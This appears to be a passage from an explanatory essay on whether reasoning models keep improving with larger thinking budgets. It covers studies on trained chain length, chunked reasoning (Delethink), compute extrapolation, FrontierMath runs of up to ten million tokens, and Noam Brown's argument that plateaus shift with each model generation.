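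Contest mathematics falls somewhere between these tasks. A solver can easily test a counting formula on a small case but often cannot quickly confirm the final integer. The Countdown result therefore supports the premise about trained length only for problems where the model can tell a good answer from a bad one.

The kind of training also mattered. Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of every token in a failed attempt, including the token that ended it. Some of that probability moves to continuations such as another check, so the model learns to keep going when its answer may be wrong. Imitation only makes the model more likely to reproduce the examples, including where they stop. When Setlur and colleagues removed the penalty for failed attempts, the number of guesses and the length of the chains of thought levelled off.

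Their survey of ten models doesn't fit this explanation very well, though. The models trained with reinforcement learning didn't extrapolate much better than DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was trained to imitate examples from R1. They suspect that these examples varied enough in length that the smaller model didn't learn a fixed stopping point.

Training with a longer token limit didn't always help. On the easy problems, a model trained with a 4,000-token limit gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. A model trained with an 8,000-token limit did best at larger budgets, and at 16,000 tokens it beat one trained with a 16,000-token limit. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the noisier training signal from very long attempts. Forecasters therefore can't use the training limit alone to predict where gains will stop.

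Even the successful model got only a small part of the way to five hours. Its budget went from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which is about 11 minutes of output. Reaching five hours, or about 900,000 tokens, would take a further increase of about 28 times. Setlur and colleagues also report that beyond a certain length the model tended to repeat earlier parts of its chain, so they could not benefit from training on longer chains.

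### Thinking in chunks up to 128K tokens

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes Delethink, a method that regularly deletes most of what a model has written so that it can think for longer without reading a longer chain. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, not the full history.

The model first thinks for up to 8K tokens. The software then keeps the problem, the first hundred tokens of the chain, which may contain a plan, and the last 4K tokens. The model reads these and writes up to 4K more, and the cycle repeats. Five rounds give a total of

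$$8\text{K} + 4 \times 4\text{K} = 24\text{K}$$

The deletions also save compute. In an ordinary chain, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows roughly with the square of the chain's length. With chunks of fixed size, the work grows in proportion to the length. Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training with chains averaging about 96K tokens would take 27 months on one H100 chip the ordinary way and seven months with Delethink.

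One copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was trained with Delethink for 1,000 steps, and other copies were trained on ordinary chains with limits of 24K and 8K tokens. Within the 24K limit, Delethink matched or beat ordinary training. The ordinary copies levelled off beyond their training limits, while the Delethink copy kept improving up to 128K tokens, which is 5.3 times its training budget and takes 43 minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second.

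As in the *e3* tests, the smaller budgets came from trimming longer attempts, so these curves couldn't have fallen. The rise past 24K still shows that some attempts reached a right answer only after that point.

Delethink's results don't quite confirm that a model can work beyond its trained length. At 128K tokens the model goes through 31 rounds, after training with five, but its context never holds much more than 8K tokens of its own text. Delethink avoids the problem of very long chains instead of teaching the model to handle them. The model also loses any result it doesn't carry forward, which can hurt performance on a task such as a crossword, where earlier answers matter throughout.

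Another experiment by Aghajohari and colleagues suggests that ordinary models level off partly because they have learned when to stop. They took the copy trained on ordinary 24K chains and ran it in chunks, with no further training. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose by nearly 4 points, almost as much as it had gained from all its reinforcement learning. The gain was larger with 8K chunks than with 16K ones. They hypothesize that a model with only a short chain in its context behaves as if it had plenty of room left, and so is slower to finish.

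### Which problems and models benefited

Aghajohari and colleagues plotted accuracy over 128 attempts against the average number of tokens for each of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, because an average across problems can't show whether longer thinking helps on all the unsolved problems or only a few. With Delethink, the model thought longer about problems 1, 8 and 20 and solved them more often. Some problems took up to 140K tokens. Other problems showed no such improvement.

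This is better evidence than a rising average that some failures come from running out of time. But the plot compares Delethink with ordinary chains, not with Delethink at a different budget, so deleting old text may have helped by removing false starts, apart from any benefit of the extra tokens.

The gains from reasoning in chunks also varied by model and were smallest for the largest one. Aghajohari and colleagues tested three models that had been trained to imitate R1 but not to reason in chunks. They compared chunked reasoning with ordinary chains of up to 32K tokens and with chains forced to continue by adding "Wait".

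| Model and exam | Ordinary chain | Forced extension | Chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.3% | 24.6% | 37.2% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 23.6% | 19.9% | 29.5% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 54.4% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 40.5% | 35.1% | 47.1% |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 52.5% |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7 to 10 points from reasoning in chunks, but the 14-billion-parameter model gained 3 points on one exam and nothing on the other. Forced extension lowered accuracy for the two smaller models, much as in other studies. Two stronger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, did about as well in chunks as with ordinary chains. That is encouraging for reducing the compute long runs need, but it doesn't show that chunks extend the range in which a strong model improves. Aghajohari and colleagues lacked the resources to train models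 of that size.

After 150 more training steps on harder problems, with a limit of 96K tokens, the small model reached 49% on the 2024 AIME with chains averaging 36K tokens. It matched or beat the earlier version even when that version had 128K tokens. So part of what looks like a limit on thinking time may disappear after a little more training. A curve for the earlier version could not have predicted the new version's results, because the model had changed.

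### Compute extrapolation, its ceiling and its slope

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, James Tillman (2026) distinguishes methods that improve only up to the largest budgets used in training from methods that keep improving beyond them. Tillman calls the second kind compute extrapolation. The term applies to long chains of thought, but also to the number of agents in a team or the number of times a looped model passes its data through the same layers.

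Tillman sets the dividing line at a budget $N$ such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used $N$ or less. The largest budget used in training would be a poor dividing line because one unusually long attempt would move it. If one attempt in 200 uses a million tokens and the others use 10,000, the long attempts account for a third of the compute, so $N$ is a million. If only one in 100,000 is that long, long attempts account for only 0.1% of the compute, so $N$ is 10,000.

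The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which accuracy stops rising. A model that improves up to $20N$ and then levels off has a ceiling of 20. The slope measures how much of the earlier trend survives beyond $N$. Let $f$ be the curve fitted to budgets below $N$. The slope is the number $p$ for which accuracy at a larger budget $C$ is

$$f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)]$$

In the hypothetical projection, $N$ is 32,000 tokens, and the fitted line predicts 37% accuracy at $N$ and 66% after five hours, or 900,000 tokens. If the slope beyond $N$, relative to the fitted line, is 1, the five-hour prediction stays at 66%. It drops to 51% with a slope of 0.5 and to 37% with a slope of 0. The ceiling would also have to be at least 28 times $N$ to cover 900,000 tokens.

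The small models' thinking budgets were extended far too little to test that. The *e3* model went to twice its training limit and the Delethink model to 5.3 times. Tillman thinks much higher ceilings are possible, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 in some cases, and that many methods may have no absolute ceiling. These are forecasts, not measurements of reasoning chains on the AIME. Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can more easily recognise partial progress. This is consistent with the difference between Countdown and multiplication.

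Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can rarely check this, because they don't know how much compute developers used per task in training. For a model trained on five-hour tasks, a five-hour run isn't extrapolation in Tillman's sense, but the same run could be far beyond the trained length of another model with an identical curve up to five minutes.

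### Ten million tokens on FrontierMath

In a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 at much larger budgets. They used 12 public problems from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Each model made ten runs per problem with up to 10 million tokens, five with feedback on whether its submissions were right and five without.

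Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points (±11.0), or 1.4 of the 12 problems. The ±11.0 probably describes the spread between models, in which case some gained almost nothing and others more than 20 points. The average gain was similar with feedback (11.9 points) and without it (11.4).

This curve measures something quite different from a curve of AIME accuracy against thinking tokens.

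| | Typical AIME curve | FrontierMath test |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens counted | thinking or output | input, output and reasoning |
| Tools | usually none | Python and a command line |
| When the text gets long | one chain continues | a summary replaces earlier turns |
| Answers | one per attempt | up to 999 per run |
| Scoring | the final answer | any right answer counts |

Input tokens can fill much of the budget. An agent rereads its context at every step, so a run with an average context of 100,000 tokens would reach 10 million tokens after about 100 steps, even if it generated only a small fraction of those tokens. Ten million tokens in this study therefore can't be converted into hours at 50 tokens a second.

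The models worked in steps of up to 16,000 reasoning tokens rather than in one chain of millions, and the software summarised earlier work whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. Like Delethink, this set-up limits how much text the model processes at once. The results suggest that a model with tools and summaries can use a very large budget, but they don't show whether it could do so in one uninterrupted chain.

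Any-correct scoring counts a problem as solved if any submission is right, as if the model could always recognise its own right answer. That ability determines whether more guesses are useful. On FrontierMath, repeated submissions raised the score by 6.4 points over the first submission alone, and 90% of that gain came within three submissions.

### How firm is the difference between old and new models?

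In the FrontierMath results, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than later models, which generally kept improving. This pattern was somewhat weaker without feedback. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope of each curve over the last doubling of the budget, from 5 to 10 million tokens, and called growth weak if it was below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget.

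With only 12 problems, that threshold is extremely sensitive to single runs. Each curve, with or without feedback, is based on 60 runs, so one run that finds its first right answer between 5 and 10 million tokens raises the score by 1.7 points and the slope by 5.5. A curve may therefore be labelled "keeps improving" because of a single success in that range, where a curve that levels off had none.

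Few runs used the full token budget. Without feedback, 94% of runs ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times, and 21 of 360 ran out of tokens. With feedback, 18 of 360 ran out. Curves may flatten partly because models could not produce new answers, or because the rule for repeated answers ended runs before they did.

Comparing long and short runs gives firmer support to the idea that newer models can use large budgets. On average, a single run of 10 million tokens solved 62.5% of the problems, while ten runs of 1 million each solved 65.3%, counting a problem as solved if any run succeeded. But for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, the single long run did better. Those models seem to have built on their earlier work, since ten fresh starts used the same total budget and needed only one success. The test had only 12 problems, so this result could change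 on another set, and newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training.

In the same study, the gain from a larger budget depended heavily on the kind of problem. On hard medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a different set-up might do better, but a missing fact is also an obvious case where more thinking may not help. A mathematics problem that needs a theorem the model doesn't know and can't derive is more like those questions than like the problems the model solved in five minutes.

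### Noam Brown's case that plateaus move

In a talk abstract, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, argues that as models improve, their performance "increasingly depends on the amount of test-time compute used". Brown lists longer chains of thought, software built around the model, and teams of agents as ways to turn more compute into better results. Brown wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute instead of single scores, and to consider large budgets when they assess safety.

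If stronger models can benefit from more compute, their accuracy curves should level off at larger thinking budgets. An older model's plateau would then be a poor guide to where the next model's curve levels off.

Brown's lecture slides for Stanford CS224R (2026), a reinforcement learning course, report that majority voting raised the accuracy of Minerva, a Google mathematics model from 2022, from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH, but levelled off before 100 samples. The slides then cover o1 and models trained to write longer chains of thought. Someone who mistook the limit of voting for a limit on thinking time would not have expected that development. The FrontierMath results, where older models level off sooner, are weak evidence for the same point.

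METR's researchers had a similar experience with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, posted under the name joelbkr, they recall expecting the curves to level off as they gave weak early models more samples, but with more data the line stayed straight. Scores from a single attempt, however, typically did level off on a logarithmic time scale. To keep improving, the system had to make many separate attempts and select the best.

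Making many attempts and keeping the best works on RE-Bench because an agent can usually see its score as it works. On the AIME, a model gets no score before it submits an answer, so it has to choose among its attempts by voting or by its own judgement. The log-linear trend on RE-Bench is therefore good evidence against assuming a plateau in general, but poor support for projecting the same trend on the AIME.

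Agents don't always use all the time they are given. METR researchers point to PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to improve a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after an average of two to four hours. A curve of score against hours allowed would flatten at that point, even though longer runs on the test tend to score higher.

Sceptics can reply that every period measured so far shows diminishing returns. Ruiloba Portilla found that in each half-year, scores stopped rising past some number of tokens, even though the best runs generally used more tokens in later half-years. Forethought notes that the straight part of a log-linear curve also has diminishing returns.

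Brown and the sceptics can both be right. Suppose two models each gain 20 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, but the older one levels off at 30,000 tokens and its successor at 300,000. The successor can gain 20 points that the older model couldn't, but those points take 270,000 extra tokens, and after that it levels off too.

The extra hours can be worth buying despite diminishing returns. At 40 dollars per million tokens, the hypothetical five-hour run costs 36 dollars per problem, compared with 60 cents for five minutes. Many users with a valuable problem would pay that if accuracy rose from 30% to 66%, but few would if it stopped at 37%.

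The trend for accuracy to level off at longer thinking times in newer models also provides little evidence about a user's current model, because each generation has different training, different stopping behavior and often different tools. The trend does give good reason to expect that some future model will make use of five hours. Finding out whether a current model does requires running it for five hours on problems it failed to solve in five minutes, and comparing the result with the same number of tokens spent on fresh attempts.
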